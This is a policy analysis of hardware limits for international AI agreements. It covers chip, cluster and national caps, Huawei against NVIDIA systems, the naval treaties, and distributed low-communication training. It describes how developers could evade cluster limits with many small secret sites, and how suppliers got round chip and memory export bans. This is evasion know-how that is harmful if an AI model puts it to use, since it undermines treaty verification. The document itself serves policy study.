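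Governments have already combined levels. The January 2026 rule sets limits on each chip and ties the quantity shipped to US sales, and the Diffusion Rule placed company limits alongside country allocations. The MIRI draft sets a cluster threshold, but it would also let its executive council, initially the United States and China, cap the world's annual production of AI chips. The cap would leave enough to replace old chips and modestly expand approved uses, and is meant to stop a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement.

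The draft also allows restrictions on how chips run inside monitored data centres, including their arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, numerical precision and links to other chips. Governments may not spread their AI chips over more places than inspectors can monitor, and the agreement's technical body can tell them to consolidate further. These rules loosely limit the number of clusters, which an ordinary cluster limit does not do.

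Such combinations are still uncommon. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Five include restrictions on bandwidth or delay between chips, and two include caps on chip production. None of the policies it lists caps the total hardware a country may hold.

### What combining them costs

A drafter who combines levels has more to define. The example contains eight numbers, and each can lead to a dispute about what counts as a chip, a cluster or a country's hardware, or about how to measure speed, memory and power. The numbers also become outdated at different rates, because speed increases much faster than power consumption.

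The October 2022 export rule drew complaints that it was hard to understand and comply with, even though it covered only chips, supercomputers and chip-making equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security received 43 comments on 78 topics. One commenter wrote that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rule, and that other companies might refuse legal sales to be safe. Another counted tens of millions of items that companies would have to mark or analyse. The Bureau disagreed that the rule was so hard to understand, but it simplified the calculations for chips a year later.

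Some of the extra numbers may also have no effect. With chips H and L, the drafter could delete five of the eight without changing the result. The three that matter are the per-chip speed limit, which rules out H, the cluster memory limit, which allows 12 L in each cluster, and the national memory limit, which allows 800 L in the country.

That would be risky, because manufacturers design new chips to suit the rules. Suppose a new chip, M, has a speed of 300 TFLOP/s, 24 gigabytes of memory and a power draw of 0.5 kilowatts. (NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming card has the same memory and is slightly faster.) M passes the per-chip test, and 53 M chips fit into a cluster with a speed of 15,900 TFLOP/s, over five times as fast as 12 L chips. The national speed and memory limits would each allow 3,333 M chips. The power limit, which made no difference before, reduces the number to 2,000.

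The country could therefore have 600,000 TFLOP/s instead of 200,000. Without the power limit, it could have almost 1,000,000. A limit that seems redundant can still protect against chips that don't exist yet. Other limits are redundant whatever manufacturers do. For example, if a cluster could have 100,000 gigabytes of memory but the whole country only 80,000, the cluster's memory limit would never matter.

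Chip M also shows how hard joint limits are to negotiate. If a treaty sets a national total of 1,000,000 TFLOP/s, one government might be able to use only a fifth of that with the chips on sale, while a rival with its own chip designers could use three fifths without breaking the treaty. Countries that can't design chips would have good reason to prefer a single limit on speed, even if they didn't intend to cheat.

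Finally, broader limits are harder to inspect. Inspectors can check a per-chip limit in a laboratory, but a cluster limit requires them to visit sites and trace cables, and a national total requires a list of all the country's AI hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. For data centres above 0.1 megawatts, or about 100 H100s, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. Most of these probably contain few or no AI chips, but inspectors would have to check. Scher and Thiergart add that inspecting small sites can intrude on people's privacy, and that some sites belong to the military.

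A strict cluster limit would make the national total harder to check because it scatters the hardware. In the example, one cluster of 800 L draws 400 kilowatts. Under the cluster limit, the same chips would be split into 67 groups drawing at most 6 kilowatts each, about as much as two electric kettles. Inspectors would have to find all 67 to confirm the total.

The MIRI draft mostly avoids this, because it lets owners keep large clusters if they declare them and requires governments to bring small ones together when inspectors can't cover them all. This is the better design for a treaty that also sets a national total. But it doesn't strictly limit what one cluster can do, so it relies on inspectors to notice if a large declared cluster starts a forbidden training run.

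## Do more chips make up for weaker ones?

The main objection to per-chip limits is that a buyer can replace a few fast chips with many slow ones. Huawei has built its AI business this way. In the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), one of the company's leaders, expected mainland China to lag in chip manufacturing for "a relatively long time". Xu said Huawei would therefore compete by joining its chips into "supernodes", groups with links fast enough for software to treat them as one computer.

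### What gets lost as chips are added

A cluster's useful output is the product of three numbers:

Useful output = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice. In the earlier example, chip H has a peak speed of 1,000 TFLOP/s and chip L has 250. At 40 percent utilisation, 1,000 H chips deliver 400,000 TFLOP/s. 4,000 L chips have the same combined peak speed, but if their utilisation is only 30 percent, they deliver 300,000. The buyer would need about 5,333 L chips to match the H chips, and these would draw 3.8 times as much power. Adding more chips may lower utilisation again. If the buyer went from 4,000 L chips to 8,000 and utilisation fell to 25 percent, output would rise by two thirds.

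Communication is a large part of the loss, because the chips must combine their updates after every batch of text. If an engineer spreads the same batch over twice as many chips, each chip computes for half as long but still exchanges about as much data. The engineer can use bigger batches instead, but beyond a certain size the extra text in each step improves the model little. The utilisation figure doesn't capture this second loss, because the chips are still busy.

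Huawei has published estimates of the first loss, but it also sells products meant to reduce that loss. According to company material in 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), communication takes more than 40 percent of training time in clusters of 100,000 chips built from ordinary servers. The same material cites a Huawei simulation in which supernodes of about 4,000 chips raised utilisation 2.75-fold. A Huawei executive gave a lower figure that week, saying that the company's interconnect raises the utilisation of a 100,000-chip cluster from 20 to 35 percent, a 1.75-fold gain (李, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*, 2026).

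The lower figure is more plausible. If communication takes 43 percent of the time, removing all of it makes training 1.75 times as fast. For training to become 2.75 times as fast, communication would have to take about 64 percent of the time. Even at 35 percent utilisation, 100,000 chips do only as much work as 35,000 running at full capacity.

Failures also increase with the number of chips. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 used 16,000 GPUs and stopped 419 times in 54 days (陶, 2026, *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*). That is about one interruption every three hours. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 64,000 would stop about every 46 minutes. But Meta reported that it still spent over 90 percent of the time training, so failures at that scale slowed the run without preventing it.

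Using more, weaker chips also takes up more space, and longer links are harder to build. Xu explained that copper cables can connect two cabinets at most. Optical cables reach further but were less reliable, so Huawei had to redesign its optical parts and add circuits that detect a fault within about 100 nanoseconds. Optical links also use a lot of power. Huawei's next supernode, with 4,096 chips, would have needed 48,000 conventional optical modules. The company says that using 5,500 units of a new design instead saves more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip.

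### CloudMatrix 384 and the NVL72

The best-documented test of the objection is Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, launched in 2025, against NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives these specifications, with speeds for dense 16-bit arithmetic:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei ÷ NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
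| Speed | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops | 1.7 |
| Memory capacity | 49.2 TB | 13.8 TB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Bandwidth between chips, one direction | 134 TB/s | 65 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |
| Power per petaflop | 1.87 kW | 0.81 kW | 2.3 |

Huawei's Ascend 910C chip is less than a third as fast as NVIDIA's, but its CloudMatrix 384 system is faster than NVIDIA's system and has far more memory. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, concluded that Huawei was a generation behind in chips and arguably a generation ahead in connecting them. The system fills 16 racks, four of which hold only switches, and needs 6,912 optical transceivers. NVIDIA announced a similar optical design for 256 H100s in 2022 but never put it into production because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

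The 910C has a TPP of about 12,500 and a memory bandwidth of 3,200 gigabytes per second, so it would fall well within the US limits of January 2026 on both measures. NVIDIA's chip exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 40,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second. A worldwide per-chip limit at the January level would therefore ban the NVL72 and allow the larger, faster machine built from 910Cs.

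The specifications describe peak speed, but Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on useful output in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. They ran DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, on the system. Each 910C generated 1,943 tokens per second, compared with an average of 1,850 for each H800 in DeepSeek's own service. Bandwidth between servers was within 3 percent of that inside a server, so the engineers could place just one of the model's specialised parts, or "experts", on each die.

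Zuo and most of the co-authors work for Huawei, and hardware tends to perform better in a controlled test than in a live service. The result is still plausible because the 910C has nearly as much memory bandwidth as the H800, and bandwidth matters most in generating text. Text generation also suits replacing fast chips with a larger number of weaker ones, because operators already divide large models among many chips. DeepSeek itself used groups of 144 H800s to generate text.

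### The systems of 2026

In 2025 Huawei announced a successor, the Atlas 950, with 8,192 chips. Its staff were still quoting figures for the full-size machine at a trade show the next year, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026*. But the machine Huawei showed in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, 华尔街见闻 reports. In September, *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026) gave 1,024 as the generation's maximum.

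NVIDIA's new system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, still has 72 GPUs. The table compares 8-bit speeds because Huawei publishes them for its new chips and developers increasingly train at that precision.

| System | Status | Chips | Speed | Speed per chip | Memory capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950, as shown | In commercial use | 1,024 | 1,000 petaflops | 1 petaflop | 256 TB of shared address space |
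| Atlas 950, as planned | Announced for late 2026 | 8,192 | 8,000 petaflops | 1 petaflop | 1,152 TB |
| Ascend 960 supernode | On sale from the third quarter of 2027 | 4,096 | 8,000 petaflops | 2 petaflops | About 1,000 TB |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Shipping | 72 | 1,260 petaflops | 17.5 petaflops | 20.7 TB |

The comparison has turned against Huawei. In 2025, five times as many chips gave it 1.7 times the speed. In 2026, 14 times as many chips give it about 80 percent of the speed, though with far more memory. The planned version would have 6.3 times the speed of a Vera Rubin rack, but with 114 times as many chips. (Xu's speech mentioned about 57 times as many, because NVIDIA was then counting each of its packages as two GPUs.)

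Comparing chips at 8 bits favours NVIDIA. At 16 bits, a Rubin GPU reaches 4 petaflops, only 60 percent more than its predecessor in the GB200. Huawei's 8-bit speed per chip has fallen. The efficiency figures of Zuo and colleagues imply that the 910C, which contains two dies, reaches about 1.5 petaflops. Huawei's progress has come from connecting more chips, and its next real increase in speed per chip is due with the Ascend 960 in 2027.

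The gap in power efficiency is probably growing too. NVIDIA claims that its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack generates about ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200 version (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*). This is the seller's own figure, and it is for running models, so it is weak evidence about training. Even a third of that gain would matter to a data centre that can't get more electricity.

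A supernode is also only one machine, and NVIDIA's customers can buy more than one rack. *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) reported that NVIDIA was shipping over 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month in December 2026. A thousand racks have a combined 16-bit speed of 288,000 petaflops. Huawei had deployed a little over 1,000 of its 910C supernodes by September, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If all of them had the full 384 chips, their combined speed was about 300,000 petaflops, roughly what NVIDIA now ships every month.

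Huawei is nevertheless finding customers outside China. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that the company opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to them on November 30. Countries that can't get NVIDIA's best chips can therefore try using a larger number of weaker ones without building a supernode themselves.

### What developers have trained on weaker chips

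DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800 chips, which matched the H100 in arithmetic speed but had less than half its NVLink bandwidth. People often cite the model as proof that chip limits don't work, but it is evidence about limits on interconnect, not arithmetic speed.

DeepSeek's technical report describes how its engineers worked around slower links between chips. They limited each token to experts on at most four servers, which reduced traffic over the slower network between servers. They also reserved 20 of each chip's 132 cores for communication, and scheduled the work so that chips computed while data was in transit. The run reached about a third of the chips' peak 16-bit speed. The slower links therefore took up about 15 percent of DeepSeek's cores and required a lot of engineering, but they didn't prevent the run.

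Huawei's own models are better evidence about slow chips. Its Pangu Ultra MoE has 718 billion parameters and uses 39 billion of them for each token. The company's engineers reported in 2025 that they had trained it on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30 percent utilisation. So a developer with enough weak chips can train a model of about DeepSeek-V3's size. By September 2026 Huawei counted more than 40 models trained from the start on Ascend chips, according to 财经网. That shows the hardware is usable, but not how large the models are or how many chips each one needed.

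Other developers have had more trouble. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips and failed, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to NVIDIA chips for training and kept Huawei's for running models. People in the industry blamed unstable hardware, slow links between chips and immature software. Software may be a smaller obstacle now, because Huawei made its chips' software open source at the end of 2025 and outsiders make up 61 percent of the people developing it.

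Electricity has been less of an obstacle in China. Patel and colleagues point out that since 2011 the country has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire US grid. They conclude that China is short of silicon, not power, so a chip that wastes electricity is a sensible choice there. Such a chip would be much less attractive where data centres wait years for a grid connection.

Chinese companies' behaviour also suggests that domestic chips are an incomplete substitute for foreign ones. Many rent NVIDIA hardware abroad for training. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing has made some companies buy domestic chips as a condition of importing foreign ones, which would hardly be necessary if the companies preferred domestic chips. They judge that the H200 is still ahead of Ascend chips in software, networking across large clusters and performance per watt, although the gap narrows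 when engineers tune everything for Huawei's hardware.

The evidence supports the objection for running models and for training with several thousand chips. It is much more limited for a training run on 100,000 weak chips, where most of the published numbers are Huawei's simulations and claims.

### The reply: weak chips are scarce too

Supporters of per-chip limits can accept all of this and reply that using more chips to make up for weaker ones is expensive. It also requires extra chips, and China has had trouble getting enough.

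Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that most Ascend chips contained dies made by TSMC in Taiwan, not by China's own SMIC. US sanctions barred TSMC from supplying Huawei, but Huawei got round them by buying about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo. Those wafers yielded 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 of the older 910B chips and 1.05 million 910Cs. At full speed, the 910Cs would equal about 830,000 H100s.

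Memory is another bottleneck. Each 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that sits beside the processor. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung, which is enough for 1.6 million chips. They also described how suppliers got round the later ban on memory exports by attaching the memory to a cheap logic chip with weak solder. Suppliers shipped the package to China legally, and buyers then removed the memory.

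Weak chips make these shortages worse. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack have almost the same 16-bit speed, at 300 and 288 petaflops. The Huawei system uses 768 processor dies and 3,072 memory stacks, while the NVIDIA rack uses 72 GPUs and 576 stacks, although its stacks are newer and each holds more than twice as much. A buyer with a fixed number of memory stacks therefore gets far less computing speed with weak chips.

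The shortage could ease. SMIC was expanding towards 50,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025, and Huawei designed its own high-bandwidth memory for the Ascend 950. But Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the permitted H200 sales would exceed twice China's 2026 output of comparable chips, which suggests that production was still limited this year.

The reply works well for export controls on China but badly for a worldwide treaty. Chips are scarce in China because the United States and its allies also restrict chipmaking equipment, memory and foundry services. If a treaty limited only the speed of each chip, TSMC could make millions of slower chips for anyone. It could even cut the same silicon into smaller chips, unless the treaty also limited performance density. Much of the effect that supporters credit to the per-chip limit comes from scarcity, which a treaty would have to create with a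 separate limit on production.

### Cruisers built to the limit

Naval arms control offers a historical test of limits on each unit. The Washington treaty of 1922 limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no total for cruisers. It limited each battleship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and also capped total battleship tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan.

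The powers scrapped battleships and, with a few exceptions, stopped building them for years, partly because the treaty also imposed a ten-year pause. But they began a race to build cruisers. Few existing cruisers were close to the 10,000-ton limit, which the drafters had set just high enough to spare Britain's Hawkins class, with its 7.5-inch guns. Once the limit existed, no admiral wanted a ship much smaller, so Britain, the United States and Japan all ordered cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. Japan's Myoko class exceeded the limit by roughly a tenth.

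A conference in Geneva failed to stop the race in 1927. Britain wanted about 70 cruisers to protect its trade routes and preferred smaller ships, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 finally set totals, and divided cruisers by the size of their guns:

| | Guns over 6.1 inches | Guns of 6.1 inches or less |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 ships, 180,000 tons | 143,500 tons |
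| Britain | 15 ships, 146,800 tons | 192,200 tons |
| Japan | 12 ships, 108,400 tons | 100,450 tons |

The American total equals exactly 18 ships at the 1922 maximum tonnage, and Japan's equals eight ships at that maximum plus four older ones of 7,100 tons. The totals largely matched what the three navies had built or planned while there was no total. A national total added after per-chip limits could likewise end up allowing most of what countries had already built or planned. France and Italy did not accept the cruiser totals.

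Designers also soon found the best ship for the new rules. Japan and the United States built large cruisers with fifteen guns of about 6 inches, which counted in the lighter category. Japan designed its Mogami class so that it could later fit bigger guns, and from 1939, when the treaties no longer bound it, it replaced the fifteen guns on each ship with ten 8-inch ones. NVIDIA similarly designed chips for China to fit within export limits. A chipmaker could also do what Japan did with the Mogami class, by disabling some of a chip's speed in software and restoring it later.

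Totals were also harder to keep than limits on each ship. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty system, and in 1936 the United States, Britain and France could agree only on limits per ship. Governments might likewise be able to agree only on per-chip limits, even if they prefer more.

An important flaw in the comparison is that two groups of chips can combine into a larger computer if the links between them are fast enough, whereas two cruisers can't combine into a battleship. A per-chip limit therefore doesn't cap the size of an AI system the way a per-cruiser limit capped the size of a ship, and in this respect a cluster is more like a ship than a chip is.

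Cruisers also took years to build in shipyards that foreign attachés could watch, so each navy knew roughly how many its rivals had. Nobody can count chips that way once they leave the factory. A chip's speed is easier to check than a ship's weight was, though, because a laboratory can measure it in an afternoon, while the naval treaties had no inspectors and relied on governments to report weights honestly.

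A ton of warship in 1930 was still worth about as much as a ton in 1922. By contrast, if chip speed doubles every 1.43 years, as it has for 16-bit arithmetic, a limit that bans only the fastest chips when governments sign it would be about one fiftieth of the speed designers could otherwise reach eight years later. Permitted chips would fall further behind each year, so the reward for breaking the limit would grow.

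## Can a large cluster be split into small ones?

A per-cluster limit on training works only if many small clusters can't do the job of a large one. It used to be safe to assume they couldn't, because chips training a model together had to combine their updates after every batch of text, and the links between buildings were too slow for that. Low-communication training can cut this traffic more than a thousandfold, so a developer might be able to train a large model on many small clusters, each within the limit.

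### How separate sites train one model

Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for exchanging updates after every batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size this way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years. Each exchange would take eight days at 60 megabits per second, and the run would need about 235,000 of them.

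DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer:

1. Every site receives the same copy of the model and a different share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy for a set number of steps, such as 100, without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates the difference between its weights before and after those steps.
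4. The sites average their differences and use the average to update the shared model.
5. Every site continues from the updated model.

With 100 steps between exchanges, the sites send 99 percent less data. The update in step 4 also carries over some momentum from earlier rounds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that this gives a much better model than plain averaging.

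Compression reduces the traffic further. A site can round each number to a few bits, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later round. It can also send data while its chips work on the next steps, so the chips don't have to wait.

The main drawback is that the copies diverge between exchanges, which makes their average less useful. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computation. By the same trend, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single site to produce an equally good model.

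Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DiLoCoX*, work out the bandwidth that three sites need for a model with 100 billion parameters. At four bytes per parameter, a full set of changes takes up 400 gigabytes. With a common method of averaging, each site has to send:

2 × (number of sites − 1) ÷ number of sites × 400 GB = 533 GB

Over a link of 1 gigabit per second, this takes 71 minutes. If each training step takes one second, the three sites would spend their time as follows:

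| Method | Data per exchange | Time to send it | Computing between exchanges | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange after every step | 533 GB | 71 minutes | 1 second | 0.02% |
| Exchange every 500 steps | 533 GB | 71 minutes | 8 minutes | About 10% |
| Exchange every 500 steps, compressed tenfold, while computing | 53 GB | 7 minutes | 8 minutes | Nearly all |

Faster links would make compression almost unnecessary. Three sites joined by three lines of 8 gigabits per second each could exchange the full 533 gigabytes in nine minutes. The lines total 24 gigabits per second, just below the MIRI draft's limit of 25, so the draft would cover the sites only through its joint-work condition.

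### What developers have trained so far

The original DiLoCo experiments used models with up to 400 million parameters. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on four groups of chips on different continents, which exchanged data about once every 67 minutes. INTELLECT-1, trained later that year on up to 112 H100s, had 10 billion parameters.

Qi and colleagues then trained a model with 107 billion parameters on 160 of NVIDIA's A800 chips, with the links between servers slowed to 1 gigabit per second. Their method was 357 times as fast as ordinary training over the same links. This was a speed test and did not produce a useful model. They stopped after 4,000 steps, when the model's prediction error was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for ordinary training. They call the difference negligible, which understates it. At the speed they reached, training on a trillion tokens would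 take more than eight years.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest completed run. About 20 participants, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200s, trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. They trained separately for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged their changes to the model. Because they compressed these changes 146-fold, each exchange took 70 seconds, and their chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time. Anyone with the hardware could join, and software checked whether each participant's contribution improved the model.

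Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres and released in 2023. It scored 67.1 percent on a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Llama 2, but only 80.6 on a test of common sense, against 84.3. *ImportAI 449* (2026) judges that such a model would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but is a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

A newer run, Orion-100B, split a 100-billion-parameter model into 16 parts and gave each chip only one. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the run reached about 65 percent of the speed of an equivalent data centre. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls it the largest decentralised run ever announced, which is true only by number of parameters. The developers used 48 A100s in five US data centres and stopped after two days because of the cost.

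| Run | Parameters | Training data | Most chips at once | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | About 160 B200s | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion tokens | 48 A100s | About 7 × 10^20 |

None of these runs shows that a developer can get around a limit of 16 H100-equivalents. A Covenant participant with eight B200s had about 18 H100-equivalents, so each site would have needed monitoring under the MIRI draft. Orion's chips were in groups small enough to stay under the limit, but all 48 together are slower than 16 H100s. Even Covenant-72B's training took only half of the 10^24 operations at which the draft would ban a run.

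However, Epoch AI finds that the largest training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for the largest runs of any kind. In late 2025 the internet runs were still about 1,000 times smaller, but they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued.

Epoch AI doubts that they will, because volunteers and small companies would have to assemble an enormous number of chips. It compares their networks with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, and with the computers that run Bitcoin. These comparisons suggest that the networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. If training runs also became longer, the networks could train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much computation as in 2025, but they would probably not catch up this decade.

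That forecast is reassuring for a government that worries only about the most advanced models. It is less reassuring for one trying to enforce a treaty with a fixed ceiling of 10^24 operations, since a run about twice the size of Covenant-72B would reach it. The forecast also assumes that large companies will keep using their own data centres, which are more efficient. If a treaty restricted those data centres, some companies might have a reason to split their training across smaller clusters instead.

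### Large sites and tiny ones

A company can also divide a training run among a few very large sites of its own. It usually does so because a utility may be able to supply several sites with a few hundred megawatts each but not one site with several gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* argues that such sites could work as a single cluster. Its example is a network of 23 data centres that are linked by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre and draw 10 gigawatts in total.

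Google has already split training across sites on a smaller scale. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training. A central program combines whatever updates have arrived without waiting for every site, so one site can fail or use older chips without stopping the rest.

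Splitting a run this way would get around a high cluster limit that applies to each building. Under a cap of 10^20 operations per second, each site could have about 101,000 H100s. Three linked sites would match the largest data centres of late 2025, which had about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A regulator can prevent this by counting linked sites together, as the US remote-access rule does. The sites are too big to hide, so officials only have to find out whether they are connected.

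A low limit forces the developer to use tiny sites instead. Dividing the same 300,000 H100s into groups of 16 would take 18,750 sites. Each could fit in an ordinary building, but the developer would have to keep all of them secret.

In either case, the developer needs at least as many chips as before. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) make this point about Europe in *Pooling Europe's compute*. At the beginning of 2026, Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents and the United States had 1.4 million. Linking data centres would help Europe with electricity and with the politics of choosing a site, but it wouldn't add chips, so a limit on the national total would still apply.

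### Rahman's simulation

Nobody has publicly trained a large model on hundreds of tiny sites, so the best evidence on whether it would work is Rahman's simulation of May 2026. It assumes a wealthy developer who wants to evade the MIRI draft while regulators actively search for secret training. The developer faces these conditions:

- each site has at most 16 H100-equivalents of speed,
- the sites are connected by ordinary internet lines of 100 megabits per second, with a delay of 100 milliseconds, and
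- the run lasts no more than about two years.

The simulator then subtracts what the developer loses by splitting the cluster. The developer loses 2 to 10 percent of the computation to long gaps between exchanges and about 1 percent to 150-fold compression. The largest loss usually comes from averaging many copies of the model that have learned from different data. Averaging leaves 15 to 90 percent of the computation, depending on the number of copies and the size of the model.

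A second adjustment accounts for model size. For a given amount of computation, a particular balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training data produces the best model. Small sites have too little memory for a model with that many parameters, so the developer trains a smaller one on more data, and each operation improves the model less.

The table gives the cheapest arrangement for several targets. The target column accounts for the losses from splitting the cluster. The last column also accounts for the model being too small, by giving the size of a well-planned run at a single site that would produce an equally good model.

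| Target in operations | Sites | Chips at each site | Hardware cost | Equivalent single-site run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (ceiling in the MIRI draft) | 2 | 16 H100s | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 3.3 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-V3) | 7 | 16 GH200s | $6.3 million | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 (threshold in the EU's AI Act) | 34 | 16 GH200s | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4, estimated) | 101 | 16 GH200s | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 |
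| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 50 A100s | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 6.6 × 10^25 (GPT-5, estimated) | 2,880 | 16 H100s | $2.3 billion | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 (threshold in California's SB 53) | 4,706 | 16 H100s | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman concludes that a developer could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training runs while staying below every proposed limit on clusters. The table supports this. Rahman also concludes that the resulting models could be as capable as today's best, and here the support is weaker. Going from 34 sites to 4,706 costs over 120 times as much but makes the equivalent single-site run only about three times as large. For $3.8 billion, the developer would get the equivalent of a run of GPT-4's size, although with better training methods than OpenAI had for GPT-4. (The last column is a little harsh, because developers often choose a smaller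 model on purpose to make it cheaper to run.)

The low end of the table is a bigger problem for the MIRI draft. A developer could reach the draft's ceiling with two sites and $1.6 million. But this problem has little to do with low-communication training, since a single site with 16 H100s would reach the ceiling in about two years.

The results for hundreds or thousands of sites are rough. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies of the model. The simulation extends these estimates to models 10 to 300 times as large, with up to 250 times as many copies. A more cautious assumption about dividing a model among sites would cut the last column roughly in half for a network of 2,000 sites. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough good training data and that every site finishes on time.

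However, some of the assumptions have turned out to be too pessimistic. The simulator originally assumed 16-fold compression, but Rahman raised this to 150-fold after Covenant-72B achieved nearly that with little loss of quality. The conclusion also doesn't depend on a two-year run, since Rahman finds that a developer could still pass the relevant thresholds in six months.

### Why the draft now limits memory

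The MIRI draft now limits memory as well as speed because of the simulation. A site with 50 A100s can train a model with about 250 billion parameters, using 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes reduces the largest model to about 91 billion parameters.

If the memory limit restricts the developer to a smaller model, the developer can train it on far more data, but each extra operation then improves it less. Alternatively, several sites can each hold part of a larger model. They then have to exchange intermediate results throughout training, and compressing those results makes the model worse.

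Either way, the developer needs more sites. Splitting 50 A100s into permitted groups takes at least four sites, and Rahman estimates about five times as many once efficiency losses are included.

The cost rises by only about half, because each site has fewer chips. (MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an earlier summary, said the cost would nearly double.) The extra sites matter more than the added cost, because there are more buildings, technicians and deliveries to keep secret.

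The memory limit is also easier to enforce than the draft's ban on networking small clusters together. MIRI's summary points out that if inspectors found one small site, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger. Under the memory limit, an inspector who finds 50 A100s in a basement can show a violation by counting them.

The limit doesn't help for the two largest targets in the table, because the simulator had already selected sites with 16 H100s, which the new rule allows. Orion-100B also suggests that dividing a model among many small sites may work better than Rahman assumed, since each of its chips had only 80 gigabytes of memory. But Orion-100B was trained on too little text to show whether the method produces a good model.

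Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, treats the memory limit as a first response. If it wasn't enough, governments could lower the size at which clusters must be monitored, but they would then have to inspect many more people. The regime Barnett describes would also restrict research on distributed training. That might slow the development of new methods, but existing methods are already public.

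### Countermeasures

Rahman recommends combining the memory limit with three other measures, and rates how well each would work:

| Countermeasure | Against companies and other private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes | Medium | Medium | Low |
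| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, but it is notable that none of the measures rates "high" against a state.

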